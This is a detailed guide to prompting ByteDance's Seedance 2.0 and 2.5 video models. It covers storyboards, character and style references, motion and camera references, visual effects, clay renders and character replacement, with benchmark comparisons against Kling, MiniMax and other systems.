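The third option is to upload a storyboard, the set of sketches and notes that film crews use to plan shots. ByteDance Seed's 15-second demo film takes its character, setting and props from three separate images. A fourth image, the storyboard, contains the shooting script, shot sizes, camera movements and on-screen text. Using separate images for appearance makes sense because a rough sketch can show where a person stands without showing what they look like.

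Luma AI uses a separate image for each storyboard frame and prompts the model to follow them in order. Its sample prompt is for a "continuous" video with "smooth transitions", so anyone who wants hard cuts would have to change that wording. Separate frames also use up the image limit faster than a single sheet.

ByteDance has published no score for storyboard input. A storyboard is probably most useful when the composition is hard to describe in words. For a simple conversation, a shot list works as well and is easier to revise.

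### A four-shot example

Suppose that a user wants a 15-second scene in which a porter brings an umbrella to the woman in the red raincoat. Image 1 is a painted portrait of the woman, Image 2 is a painted portrait of the porter, and Image 3 is a painting of the empty platform. The prompt could be:

> @Image 1 defines the woman's face, hair and red raincoat. Ignore its background.
>
> @Image 2 defines the porter's face, gray beard and blue uniform. Ignore its background.
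>
> @Image 3 defines the railway platform, its lamps and its wet paving.
>
> It is night, with light rain and warm light from the lamps. All shots have the same painted style as the images. There are four shots, joined by hard cuts. The woman is always on the left and looks right. The porter is always on the right and looks left. Nobody else appears.
>
> 0–4s: Wide shot, eye level, static camera. The woman waits under a lamp. The porter walks in from the right, carrying a closed black umbrella.
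>
> 4–8s: Medium shot of the woman, eye level, slow push-in. She notices the umbrella and smiles.
>
> 8–11s: Medium shot of the porter, eye level, static camera. He holds out the closed umbrella.
>
> 11–15s: Wide shot of both, eye level, slow pull-back. The woman takes the umbrella and opens it over the two of them.

A wide shot shows people from head to toe with their surroundings, and a medium shot shows them from about the waist up. The camera moves toward the subject in a push-in and away from it in a pull-back. The opening wide shot shows where both characters stand, so viewers can follow the closer shots. Each shot has one main action that fits into three or four seconds, and at most one camera movement.

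The camera choices are deliberately ordinary because Huang and colleagues found that, across all 14 systems, common camera instructions worked far more often than unusual ones. Eye-level views scored 76.0 out of 100 and static cameras 73.6, compared with 26.6 for tracking shots, where the camera travels with the subject, and 14.3 for tilted angles. Hard cuts are also the safest transition. When the researchers asked for a dissolve, where one picture fades into the next, the systems made a hard cut 45.9% of the time and a dissolve only 28.5%.

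The user could add a storyboard of four simple sketches in a row as Image 4. The prompt would then say that Image 4 defines only the composition of each shot, so that the final video doesn't take on the look of the sketches. Luma AI recommends changing one thing at a time if a shot comes out wrong, since it is otherwise hard to tell which change made the difference.

### How references hold a character and a style

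The words "red raincoat" could describe many different coats. Seedance 2.0 generates all the shots together from noise, so even without a reference image they can end up with the same coat, but only by influencing each other while each is still unclear. A reference portrait gives every shot the same finished picture to match. The woman in the fourth shot can then be matched directly to the portrait, even if she was tiny in the first.

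To keep characters and style the same across shots, the model has to be able to use the reference throughout the video without making it one of the frames. *Rethinking Position Embedding as a Context Controller* (2026) describes how two published systems, HunyuanCustom and Stand-In, do this through position encoding. They place the reference image's tokens before the start of the video, as if at a negative time, or outside the edges of the picture. The video tokens can still attend to the reference image, but its position keeps it separate from the footage. Seedance 2.0 may do something similar.

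*Seedance 2.0* gives separate ratings for several kinds of reference:

| What the model copies | Task following (1–3) | Reference alignment (1–5) | Best alignment by a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject from an image | 2.80 | 3.18 | 2.71 (Kling O1) |
| Subject from a video | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.50 (Kling 3 Omni) |
| Subject from an image, plus audio | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.05 (Kling 3 Omni) |
| Style | 2.57 | 2.37 | 1.85 (Vidu Q2 Pro) |

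Seedance 2.0 nearly always followed the instruction to copy the subject, and 95% of the clips with a video reference got the full 3 points for task following. Resemblance to the reference averaged 3.18, only slightly above the middle of the scale, so a recognizable likeness is more likely than an exact match. Video probably works a little better than a still image because it shows the subject from more angles and with more expressions.

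Seedance 2.0 is clearly weaker at matching a reference style. Its style alignment score of 2.37 is below the middle of the scale, although it still beats the competitors that support the feature. A style is also harder to specify than a face because it can include brushwork, colors, lighting and the amount of detail, so it makes sense to describe the most important of these in words as well as supplying the picture. Starting from a finished image in the right style is another option. ByteDance reports that image-to-video preserves special styles such as felt, oil painting and Chinese *gongbi*, a traditional style of fine, detailed brushwork.

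ByteDance also tested style and subject references together. It found that competing models often wrongly treated the task as editing the reference image, and that Seedance 2.0 responded more accurately.

These ratings cover whole clips, so they don't show how well a likeness is kept from one shot to the next. Huang and colleagues used software to compare the same character's face in different shots, but they tested text prompts without reference files. Seedance 2.0 scored 78.3 out of 100, the best of the 14 systems, so it does comparatively well even before the user adds a portrait. It also scored 94.1 for keeping characters and objects consistent apart from their faces, and 86.1 for backgrounds. The face score comes from a different method, so the lower number doesn't prove that faces change more than clothes.

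### How closely the result follows the shot plan

The most relevant of ByteDance's own tests cover editing rhythm, combinations of shots and long scripts. All scores in this table are out of 5, and the last row is for image-to-video:

| Type of prompt | Seedance 2.0, motion | Seedance 2.0, following the prompt | Kling 3.0, motion | Kling 3.0, following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing rhythm | 4.21 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
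| Combined shot instructions | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| Long script | 3.57 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 2.86 |
| 15-second script with a starting image | 3.40 | 3.87 | 3.07 | 3.00 |

The clips in the top row had some of the best motion that Seedance 2.0 produced, but they followed their instructions only moderately well. A director can therefore expect a sequence to move convincingly, but it may differ from what they planned. For example, it could have an extra shot, or a medium shot where they asked for a close-up.

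The same pattern appears elsewhere in *Seedance 2.0*. Across all text-to-video prompts, the model's motion score was only 0.32 points higher than its prompt-following score. The gap was 1.12 for framing and composition and 1.07 for both editing rhythm and visual style, the three largest gaps among the 30 categories. All three categories concern choices that a director makes. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro followed framing instructions better than Seedance 2.0, scoring 3.50 to 3.13.

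The 15-second scripts with a starting image worked better, possibly because the image already establishes the characters, place and style, so the prompt can mostly describe the action and the camera. If so, pictures are worth supplying even for a scene that words could describe.

Small differences in the table mean little, because each category probably contained few prompts. The decimals in the scores are consistent with averages over 14 clips for editing rhythm, 7 for long scripts and 15 for the image-to-video scripts. With seven clips, rating one clip a point higher raises the average by 0.14. The leads over Kling 3.0 on editing rhythm and on the 15-second scripts are large enough to take seriously, but the lead on long scripts is less certain.

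Huang and colleagues, from Tianjin University and Peking University, independently tested Seedance 2.0 with 300 scripts. It came first on clips of 4 and 8 seconds and second on 15-second clips, just behind MiniMax H3, a model with downloadable weights. The scores below are out of 100 and come from the shorter clips, except for the overall score at 15 seconds.

| | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax H3 | Kling 3.0 |
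|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, 4 and 8 seconds | 79.6 | 78.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall, 15 seconds | 79.2 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| Requested transitions present | 97.1 | 95.2 | 97.4 |
| Right type of transition | 80.2 | 90.0 | 39.7 |
| Timing of cuts | 70.0 | 59.8 | 82.4 |
| Camera size, angle and movement | 58.1 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
| Same face in different shots | 78.3 | 65.3 | 58.6 |

Seedance 2.0 nearly always makes a transition where the script has one, but it times transitions less precisely than Kling 3.0. If a cut has to land on a particular drumbeat, the user will probably have to adjust it in an editing program. Kling 3.0, however, turned more than 90% of the requested gradual transitions into hard cuts.

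All three models have low camera scores, though Seedance 2.0's 58.1 was the highest in the whole test. When a system missed a camera instruction, it most often used a static camera, a wider view or an eye-level shot. These errors are easy to overlook because the shot still looks normal.

When scripts were longer and had more shots, the share of videos with the right number of shots fell from 81.3% to 60.0% among the seven general-purpose models that can make several shots natively, including Seedance 2.0. The models also increasingly added unrequested shots. This is a reason to plan four clear shots for 15 seconds rather than eight.

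A beautiful clip is weak evidence that the model followed the plan. Huang and colleagues found almost no relationship between a system's score for visual appeal and its overall rank. *Beyond Coherence* (2026), which tests editing techniques, reaches a similar conclusion and also finds that current models handle continuous action much better than montages of separate events. The umbrella scene is continuous, so it should be easier than a montage that alternates between the woman's childhood and her old age.

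### What goes wrong

A character's face may drift from shot to shot, with a slightly different nose or age each time. This is easiest to spot by comparing one frame from each shot side by side. A clear portrait and larger faces in the opening shot should help, because a face only a few cells wide in the latent grid can hold little detail.

Groups of characters are harder to keep consistent. In a scene with five passengers, one might disappear after a cut, or two might swap coats. MAVIN's tests suggest how this can happen, since identities began to blend when Liu and colleagues removed the rule that limits each shot to the portraits of its own characters.

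Seedance 2.0's scores for groups are mixed. It did very well on text prompts that give several characters or objects different features, scoring 4.43 for motion and 3.86 for following the prompt. But for group motion from a starting image, it scored only 3.00 for motion and 2.88 for following the prompt, the latter no better than Seedance 1.5 pro's score. For a crowd scene, it may help to show everyone in one wide shot and then cut to only one or two people at a time.

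Other errors break the conventions that editors use to keep a scene easy to follow, the best known of which is the 180-degree rule. In the umbrella scene, the rule keeps the camera on one side of an imaginary straight line through the woman and the porter, so she remains on the left and he remains on the right. If the camera crosses the line at a cut, the two swap places and may seem to have turned away from each other. To avoid this, the example prompt specifies each character's side and the direction they look.

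*PACE* (2026) points out that viewers don't notice a character shifting slightly within the frame, but they do notice one changing sides. It checks for this by comparing the left-to-right order of the characters before and after each cut. In the sequence it tests, 20 cuts have a subject in the shots on both sides of the cut, and the order holds for all 32 pairs of characters.

A cut can also change the camera angle too little. Editors usually move the camera by at least 30 degrees between two shots of the same subject, because a smaller change looks like a mistake. *MTAVG-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of scenes with several speakers, includes an example where the new angle is so similar that the picture seems to jump. In another, the character stays in view but the camera misses the important hand movement. A prompt can reduce both risks by changing the shot size at each cut and naming the important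 detail, such as "her hands opening the umbrella".

Objects can also return to an earlier state. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *PersonaShot* that even visually impressive videos often reset physical states, change a character's mood abruptly or break spatial relations between shots. In the example, the umbrella might open in the second shot and be closed again in the third, so the prompt calls it "closed" in both the first and third shots. For a longer scene, it is worth repeating the state of anything that changes, such as a half-empty glass or a wet coat.

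ByteDance's evaluators also look for camera jumps across the line, badly matched shot sizes, repeated coverage and uneven pace. Repeated coverage means several shots show the same thing without adding anything, such as three views of the woman waiting. Pace is uneven if, for example, one shot lasts nine seconds and the other three are very short. A shot list that gives each shot its own purpose and a set length makes both problems less likely. *Seedance 2.0* doesn't report how often any of these errors occur, so there is no figure for how much a careful prompt reduces them.

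If three shots are good and one is bad, it may be quicker to generate the bad one again and join the clips afterward.

### Longer sequences in version 2.5

According to ByteDance Seed, the 30-second limit of version 2.5 is long enough for several connected shots with a setup, development, turning point and resolution. The company also reports better shot transitions and scene changes, and a main subject that stays stable across cuts. The higher file limits should also help, since users can supply separate pictures of each character and place.

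The extra time can also be used for one long shot. Two of the company's examples are single takes, including one that follows a singer from her dressing room through a corridor and onto the stage. A long take avoids the problems of cutting, but the model still has to keep the singer consistent as the setting changes.

A 30-second version of the umbrella scene could have eight shots at the same pace, or keep the same four shots at roughly twice the length. Keeping four is probably safer, because earlier models were more likely to produce the wrong number of shots as scripts got longer. Huang and colleagues tested only version 2.0, so it's unclear how much 2.5 has improved on this.

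## Copying camera work, motion and effects from a reference video

A portrait can show Seedance 2.0 what a character looks like. To show how the character should dance or how the camera should move around them, the user can upload a motion reference, a video that supplies movement but not people or a setting. The model can also copy a visual effect from a clip.

A clip always contains more than the user wants. Suppose a video shows a street dancer who spins and bursts into sparks while the camera circles. The model has to separate:

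- the path of the camera
- the movement of the dancer's body
- the timing, such as a pause before the spin
- the visual effect, in this case the sparks
- the appearance of the dancer and the street

### Why one element is hard to copy without the others

A video shows only how things move across the picture, and different causes can produce the same movement. Suppose that someone at a distance of Z meters steps sideways by s meters while the camera slides sideways by c meters. In pixels, they move across the picture by

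f (s − c) / Z

where f is the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels. Say f is 1,000 and the person is 5 meters away. If they step half a meter to the right, they move 100 pixels. If they stand still and the camera slides half a meter to the left, they also move 100 pixels. The background usually shows what happened, because a wall 10 meters away stays put if only the person moved but shifts by 50 pixels if the camera did. On a dark stage there is no such clue.

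Size is ambiguous too. A camera that slides 5 centimeters past a toy half a meter away produces the same 100-pixel shift, so you can't tell from the picture alone how far the camera traveled. *OmniDirector* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the team behind Kling, points out that a camera path from one scene often causes severe distortion in a scene of a different size.

Training data is another obstacle. To learn to copy only the camera work, a model would ideally train on pairs of videos with the same camera path but different contents, but such pairs are rare in real footage. Some teams make them with game engines, though Liu and colleagues find these videos too simple to teach complicated camera work or cuts.

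### How published systems do it

OmniDirector removes the appearance of the reference before the video model receives it:

1. One program finds the cuts in the reference, and another estimates the camera's position and direction in each frame.
2. The system draws what that camera would see in an empty room made of colored grid lines. White frames mark the cuts.
3. The video model receives this grid video along with the user's picture and prompt, and generates new footage that follows the same camera path.

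The empty room has no dancer or street to copy. It also solves the training data problem, because any video can supply its own grid. The team trained the system on 1.8 million internet videos. During generation, the grid guides only the early, noisy steps, which settle the layout of the picture. When the team used the grid in every step, the average error in the camera's rotation rose from 2.64 to 4.15 degrees.

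*MotionAdapter* (2026) describes a method that copies movement in general. It uses the video model's attention between frames to work out where each part of the reference picture goes next. The result is a motion field, with an arrow for each point. While generating the new video, the method repeatedly adjusts the noisy latents to reduce the difference between the new video's motion field and the reference's. The motion field contains no colors or textures, so the prompt can determine the appearance.

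However, an arrow can combine camera movement with body movement. *MoRight* (2026) separates them by generating two versions of the video at once. In the first, the camera is static, so all the movement belongs to the subject. The model then carries that movement over to the second version, which adds the requested camera path.

ByteDance has not disclosed how Seedance 2.0 copies motion.

### Preparing the clip and the prompt

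The best reference is a short clip with one clear movement. For copying a dance, it makes sense to use a static camera and keep the whole body in view. A clip used to copy a camera move should show a subject that stays still. These choices remove most of the ambiguity described above.

Because many services refuse real faces, Luma AI's *Seedance 2.0 Complete Guide* suggests alternatives such as silhouettes and distant figures. These work well for motion references, which don't need a face.

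The prompt should then specify whether to copy the camera movement or the body movement. For a dance, Luma AI's *How to Prompt Seedance 2.0* recommends calling the video a motion reference only and asking for its choreography and rhythm. For camera work, the company's other guide limits the video to "the camera movement and pacing".

The new subject can come from a reference image or a first frame. The rest of the prompt describes the new scene.

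**A camera move.** Suppose that the user wants the camera to rise and circle the woman in the red raincoat. They film a parked bicycle with a phone, walking around it in a half circle while lifting the phone from knee height to above their head. A bicycle is a better stand-in than a coffee cup because it is closer to the woman's size. The prompt could be:

> @Video 1 defines only the camera path and its speed. Ignore the bicycle, the yard and the sound.
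>
> @Image 1 defines the woman's face, hair and red raincoat. Ignore its background.
>
> @Image 2 defines the railway platform, its lamps and its wet paving.
>
> At night, the woman stands still under a lamp, holding an open black umbrella. The video is one continuous shot with no cuts, in the same painted style as the images.

The result is also easy to check because the woman stands still. If she turns on the spot while the platform behind her stays fixed, the model has applied the camera's movement to her.

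Now suppose the woman and the porter fence with closed umbrellas. The reference video is a five-second animation of two mannequins, one gray and one blue, fencing with sticks in front of a static camera.

> @Video 1 defines only the fencing moves and their timing. Ignore the mannequins' appearance and the empty studio. The gray mannequin corresponds to the woman in @Image 1, the blue mannequin to the porter in @Image 2, and the sticks to closed black umbrellas. @Image 3 defines the railway platform, its lamps and its wet paving. The woman and the porter fence playfully on the empty platform at night. Use a wide shot with a static camera and no cuts, in the same painted style as the images.

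Without the second paragraph, the model would have to infer who makes which moves. The prompt names the action, and the reference clip supplies the individual thrusts and parries.

### Showing a camera move or describing it

Describing a camera move in words is less work, but the results are uneven. *Seedance 2.0* reports that the model scored 2.71 out of 5 for motion, 3.00 for preserving the image and 3.14 for following the prompt in image-to-video tests of advanced camera movement. None of the five competing models scored above 3.14 on any of these measures, and Kling 3.0 tied with Seedance 2.0 on motion.

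Text-to-video scored higher in the same category, with 3.77 for motion and 3.46 for following the prompt. One possible reason is that a starting image limits where the camera can go. If the camera circles a character, the model has to invent what the image doesn't show and make it fit. The image-to-video scores are also less certain, as they probably come from only seven clips.

A reference clip can help because a text prompt leaves many details of a camera move unspecified. "The camera circles her" could mean a quarter turn or a full one, at any height and speed. However, ByteDance didn't test the same moves with and without a clip, so the argument for using one rests on the weak results from text prompts.

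A written prompt is probably enough for common camera moves. The BytePlus guide on fal lists terms that users of version 2.5 can write directly, including "push in", "orbit", "dolly zoom" and "bullet time". For less common terms, it recommends adding what the viewer should see. For example, it describes a rack focus as leaves in the foreground gradually blurring while a person behind them becomes sharp. A reference clip is more useful for a move with several parts or unusual timing, such as a camera that creeps forward, stops, then swings around a corner.

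### How closely Seedance 2.0 copies a movement

*Seedance 2.0* compares the model with three competitors on motion references:

| | Task following (1–3) | Reference alignment (1–5) | First-frame preservation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 2.60 | 2.64 | 2.71 |
| Kling 3 Omni | 2.20 | 1.97 | 4.31 |
| Kling O1 | 2.19 | 1.68 | 3.46 |
| Vidu Q2 Pro | 1.92 | 1.14 | 2.57 |

Seedance 2.0 usually attempted to copy a movement when asked, and it copied movements better than the other models. But its score for copying movements, 2.64, is below the middle of the scale and below its 3.18 for copying a subject from an image. A generated dance will probably resemble the reference without matching every step.

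There is also independent evidence. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRef-Compass*, mainly test how well models copy the appearance of people, objects and places, but *ORAV* (2026) also covers motion, camera and effect references. Its 380 tasks each combine 2 to 10 files. An AI judge compared the systems' videos in pairs, and it agreed with human experts in 86% of the cases where it could be checked and neither side called a tie. The table shows how often each system would be expected to beat a randomly chosen competitor, in percent:

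| Tasks that include | Seedance 2.5 | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax H3 | Kling 3 Omni | Wan 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A motion reference | 71.0 | 65.7 | 42.4 | 40.9 | 30.1 |
| A camera reference | 65.4 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 28.9 | 25.0 |
| An effect reference | 82.6 | 71.4 | 58.3 | 7.7 | 30.0 |

Both Seedance versions are well ahead on tasks with a motion reference, which supports ByteDance's own ranking. Version 2.5 improves on 2.0 for motion and effects but not noticeably for camera work, where MiniMax H3 does equally well. These figures cover the whole task, including the characters and the setting, so they don't show separately how well a system copied the movement.

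### How accurately it copies the camera

ByteDance doesn't score camera copying separately from body movement, but Liu and colleagues measured it for OmniDirector. They used software to estimate the camera's path in the reference and generated videos, then compared the two paths. Their 1,094 test cases included single shots and sequences with cuts. They tested Seedance 2.0 and *CamCloneMaster* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a system designed specifically for copying camera movement.

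| | Seedance 2.0 | CamCloneMaster | OmniDirector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in rotation | 8.3° | 4.1° | 2.6° |
| Average error in direction of travel | 50.0° | 27.5° | 16.8° |
| Cuts less than three frames off | 4.2% | 2.2% | 96.5% |
| Shots with content leaked from the reference | 20.9% | 11.6% | 3.4% |

Seedance 2.0 turned the camera roughly as the reference did, but often moved it in the wrong direction. With an error of 50 degrees, a camera that should travel straight ahead would drift more sideways than forward. A team at Kuaishou, which competes with ByteDance, designed both the test and the winning system, so the exact gap deserves some caution. The results don't contradict *ORAV*, because Seedance 2.0 can be among the best general-purpose models at this and still be much less precise than a specialized tool.

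Seedance 2.0 almost never reproduced the reference video's cuts at the right moment, although it nearly always includes cuts specified in a written script. To copy an edited sequence, it therefore makes sense to write the cuts into the prompt, or to copy each shot separately and join the results.

### Lively motion or a faithful first frame

Kling 3 Omni's big advantage is in first-frame preservation, which measures how well the video keeps the opening image the user supplied. It scored 4.31, against 2.71 for Seedance 2.0. ByteDance says Kling 3 Omni tends to leave the first frame almost unchanged but produces weaker motion, while Seedance 2.0 makes livelier video but alters the frame more.

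Keeping to the picture can conflict with copying the clip's motion because both inputs affect how the video starts. If the woman's arms are at her sides in the picture but raised at the start of the dance, the model has to change the picture or depart from the dance. Changing the picture doesn't guarantee good motion, though, as Vidu Q2 Pro had the lowest score on all three measures.

Preserving the first frame matters most when viewers will notice any change, such as in a perfume bottle's printed label, an illustration that a client has approved, or a frame that has to match the end of the previous shot. Kling 3 Omni is the safer choice for these jobs. Another option is to use Seedance 2.0 without a motion clip and describe a simple movement in words. In ordinary image-to-video tests, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.31 for preserving the image, slightly above Kling 3.0's 3.18.

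In a dance, fight or sports scene, movement usually matters more than keeping small details, such as the folds in a coat, unchanged. A reference image of the character may then work better than a first frame because it doesn't fix the opening pose. A user who needs both a lively dance and an exact opening can redraw the first frame so that its pose and camera angle match the start of the reference video.

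### Visual effects and creative references

An effect reference shows a change that would be hard to describe in words, such as a statue crumbling into butterflies. The user wants the same change, with the same shapes and timing, to happen to something else.

*VFXMaster* (2025) describes one way to copy an effect from a reference video. The model receives the video and the user's picture, and learns to apply the effect to the picture. An attention mask lets the effect through but blocks the rest of the video, so the reference video's subject shouldn't appear in the result. The system can also adapt quickly to an unfamiliar effect using a single video.

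ByteDance lists three versions of this task for Seedance 2.0: using an effect or creative reference alone, with a reference image, or with a first frame. Its April 2026 comparison table marks all three as unsupported by Kling 3 Omni, Kling O1 and Vidu Q2 Pro. The company gives no separate scores for them, so the best evidence is the *ORAV* result above. Kling 3 Omni's expected win rate of 7.7% on tasks with an effect reference is consistent with ByteDance's table, but MiniMax H3 did reasonably well, so Seedance is no longer the only option.

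"Creative reference" is a looser term. In one example for version 2.5 in the BytePlus guide on fal, the user applies the editing rhythm, transitions and subtitle style of a travel video to their own photographs. The prompt excludes the people and places in the original video.

Describing a familiar effect in words may be worth trying before using a reference video. In image-to-video tests of transformation effects, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.50 for both motion and prompt following, better than its results for advanced camera movement.

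### Signs of a failed copy

The most obvious failure is that people or settings from the reference appear in the new video. In the fencing example, the porter might have a smooth blue head, or the platform might turn into an empty studio. *ORAV* calls this reference substitution. Of its judge's explanations for rejecting videos as unusable, 95% mentioned material copied or replayed from a reference. That figure covers all five systems, and the worst examples it describes came from Wan 3.0.

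If an explicit instruction to ignore the leaked element doesn't work, the user can refilm the movement against a plain background.

A partial copy is harder to notice. One *ORAV* task used a clip of a basketball player who stretches a leg forward and lowers the ball in mid-air before dunking. One system produced an ordinary dunk that looked fine on its own but lacked the distinctive mid-air movement. ByteDance reports that competing models often fail to capture complete body movements and, judging by its alignment score, Seedance 2.0 sometimes does too. The best check is to compare frames from the reference and the result side by side at each stage of the movement.

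The model can also copy a movement correctly but give it to the wrong person. For example, the woman might stand and watch while an unknown passenger fences with the porter. A prompt that matches each performer in the clip to a character, as the example does, should make this less likely.

Sometimes a reference file has no effect, and the camera stays still or the character just walks. A test with only the motion clip and one character can show whether the other files are the cause.

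Some jobs produce no video. In the *ORAV* test, Seedance 2.0 produced 359 of the 380 videos and version 2.5 produced 362, while Kling 3 Omni produced all 380.

### Clay renders in version 2.5

A clay render is a 3D animation without colors or surface textures, usually plain gray. Like OmniDirector's empty room, it shows movement and space but little else that could carry over into the generated video. ByteDance Seed says version 2.5 handles clay renders better, along with motion and creative references.

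The BytePlus guide on fal calls them blockouts and distinguishes between coarse and fine ones.

A coarse blockout uses simple shapes to plan where everyone goes and how the camera moves. In the guide's example, a tall cylinder stands for a museum guide and a rectangular block for the display cart she pushes. The prompt matches each shape to a character or object, and images show what each one looks like. The guide advises leaving out arms and wings unless the animation shows their whole movement, because otherwise they can make the result stiff or confuse the model. For the umbrella fight, this means animating the mannequins' arms from start to finish.

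A fine blockout already has the complete shapes, and the model only adds materials, colors and light. In the guide's example, a gray animated sculpture becomes brass and blue glass in a gallery, while its rotation and the camera path stay the same. Path lines, axes and camera symbols can end up in the result unless the user hides them in the 3D program before exporting the video.

In *RenderBench*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a job much like the second kind. They built 3D copies of 12 real scenes and gave each model a simplified render along with photographs of the real place. They compared the results with real footage of the same action. Seedance 2.5 came closest in overall appearance and especially in color, with an average color error of 2.8, compared with 4.6 for MiniMax H3 and 10.8 for the untreated render.

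MiniMax H3 was slightly better at keeping the right depth (an error of 0.114 against 0.133) and at moving objects along the right paths. Seedance 2.5 is therefore a good choice for giving a planned scene a realistic look, but not clearly the best for preserving its exact layout. The test also favors scenes that are easy to rebuild in 3D, so it provides little evidence about flowing water, loose clothing or an outdoor crowd.

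## Replacing a character and extending a clip

Seedance 2.0 can also edit an existing clip, for example by replacing a character, or make it longer. In both cases, viewers will see the source video in the finished film, so most of it has to stay intact.

### What a replacement has to change

Suppose a filmmaker likes the 15-second umbrella scene but wants a train conductor in place of the porter. The face, hair, body and clothes have to change. So do the porter's effects on the rest of the picture, such as his shadow, his reflection in the wet paving and his grip on the umbrella. If the conductor is taller, she holds the umbrella higher, and the woman's arm may have to move to reach it.

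The woman, the platform, the rain, the camera work and the cuts should stay the same. The conductor also has to repeat the porter's performance, entering and holding out the umbrella at the same moments.

*Kiwi-Edit* (2026) tests replacements based on a reference image and rates the new subject's identity, its consistency over time and its physical fit with the scene, including shadows. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the comparison in *MoCha* (2026), Kling and the research system HunyuanCustom kept the new character's looks but lost the original movement and didn't blend the character naturally into the scene.

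The quality of a replacement is hard to measure because there is no real footage of the conductor giving the porter's performance. *ReXMo* (2026) therefore has each system replace a character and then put the original character back, and compares the final video with the real one.

### How published systems confine an edit

*Kiwi-Edit* adds the source video's features to the video being generated, position by position, but includes the reference image's tokens in the input sequence. Seedance 2.0 may well combine the same two methods.

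A system from the Chinese company Tencent also predicts where each edit belongs. Long, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoinVE-200K*, describe a network that produces two things for each instruction. The first is a mask M, which is close to 1 in the area to edit and close to 0 elsewhere. The second is a number g, which is close to 1 for a local edit, such as removing a hat, and close to 0 for a change to the whole picture, such as a new art style. Together they set the instruction's weight at each point:

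w = 1 − β g (1 − M)

With β at 0.3, an instruction to remove a hat has a weight of 1 on the hat and 0.7 everywhere else. An instruction to turn the video into a watercolor has a weight of 1 everywhere. The system combines instructions by taking a weighted average of their effects at each point, so the hat instruction has more influence on the hat than elsewhere.

The limit is soft because cutting an instruction off completely outside its area can destabilize the network. The full system scored 89.45 out of 100 for keeping edits in the right place, compared with 84.43 for a version without masks that received all the instructions as one prompt.

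### Replacing the porter

For the conductor, the user uploads the umbrella scene as Video 1 and a painted portrait of her as Image 1. At 15 seconds, the scene just fits the limit for reference video in version 2.0. It also contains no real faces, which many services would refuse. The prompt could be:

> Edit @Video 1. Replace only the porter with the conductor in @Image 1. @Video 1 is the only source for the woman, the platform, the actions, the camera work, the cuts and the sound. @Image 1 defines the conductor's face, short black hair and green uniform. Ignore its background. There is exactly one conductor, and the porter never appears. The conductor takes over all of the porter's entrances, movements and pauses, with the same timing and path. Her shadow and her reflection in the paving match her. Do not change the woman, the umbrella, the platform, the rain or the order of events.

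The structure follows the BytePlus guide on fal, which recommends naming the source video as the "sole editing master" and stating how many of the new object should appear. Luma AI has similar but shorter prompts for version 2.0. One replaces a red car with a vintage blue motorcycle that keeps the car's speed and position.

The prompt has to specify which clothes the new character wears. In this example, the conductor wears her own uniform. To have another actor play the porter, the user would write that the image defines only the face, hair and build, and that the blue uniform stays. CapCut's *Seedance 2.5 Prompt Guide for Advertisers* has a ready-made prompt that also lists skin tone, age and body proportions among the features to keep the same in every frame.

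In version 2.5, an edited clip takes its length and aspect ratio from the source video, and the user can't set either. The length may differ from the source by up to about 0.3 seconds. At 24 frames a second, that is about seven frames, enough to put the picture visibly out of sync if the user adds the original soundtrack back. The guide recommends source videos under 20 seconds and one to five reference images.

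Luma AI advises making one major change at a time. If the filmmaker also wants snow instead of rain, they would replace the porter first and change the weather in a second run. However, each run can introduce unintended changes, so the filmmaker may want to try both edits together first. ByteDance reports that Seedance 2.0 handles prompts with several edits better than competing models do.

The second shot shows only the woman, so the replacement should not change it. If it does, the user can put the original shot back in an editing program. The handover in the fourth shot needs the closest look because the conductor, the woman and the umbrella all touch.

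### How well Seedance 2.0 edits

*Seedance 2.0* compares four models on editing. Editing consistency measures how well the parts that should stay the same survive.

| | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3 Omni | Kling O1 | Vidu Q2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task following (1–3) | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.02 |
| Reference alignment (1–5) | 3.79 | 2.71 | 3.03 | 2.58 |
| Editing consistency (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.09 | 2.78 | 2.22 |

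Kling O1 was slightly better at making the kind of edit the user asked for, but the top three models were so close on this that their order means little. Seedance 2.0 was clearly better at matching the reference and leaving everything else unchanged.

Elsewhere, ByteDance reports overall editing consistency of 3.54 for Seedance 2.0 and 3.37 for Kling 3 Omni, a much smaller lead than in the table. First-frame preservation, where Kling is far stronger, seems to make up about a fifth of the overall score, so the figures in the table are probably more relevant to editing an existing clip.

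A high score for preserving the original can be misleading on its own, because a model can get one by leaving the video unchanged. In tests by Long and colleagues, VACE, an older open system, scored 87.83 out of 100 for preservation but only 3.98 for making the requested edits.

Seedance 2.0 did well on both in the same tests, which used 361 short videos and asked for several edits at once. An AI model judged the results against a checklist:

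| | Seedance 2.0 | Kling O3 | CoinVE-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested edits made | 85.34 | 86.91 | 87.97 |
| Edits kept to the right area | 87.71 | 80.93 | 89.45 |
| Other content preserved | 93.91 | 84.51 | 90.83 |

CoinVE-Edit is the researchers' own system, and Kling O3 is apparently another name for Kling 3 Omni. The comparison with Kling supports ByteDance's result, because Kling was again slightly better at making the edits and Seedance was much better at preserving everything else. The test clips contained no cuts, though, so they were easier in that respect than the umbrella scene.

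Results for replacing people are less favorable. *HumanCtrl-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study for the technology arm of the Chinese retailer JD, compared five models. Software measured how closely the new face resembled the reference portrait and how well the original clothes were preserved, with 1 meaning a perfect match. An AI judge also scored each replacement from 0 to 4.

| | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 | Wan 3.0 | Kling 4.0 | MiniMax H3 |
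|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the new person | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.696 | 0.553 | 0.415 |
| Original clothes kept | 0.912 | 0.916 | 0.798 | 0.718 | 0.882 |
| Checklist score (0–4) | 3.265 | 3.118 | 3.441 | 3.343 | 3.157 |

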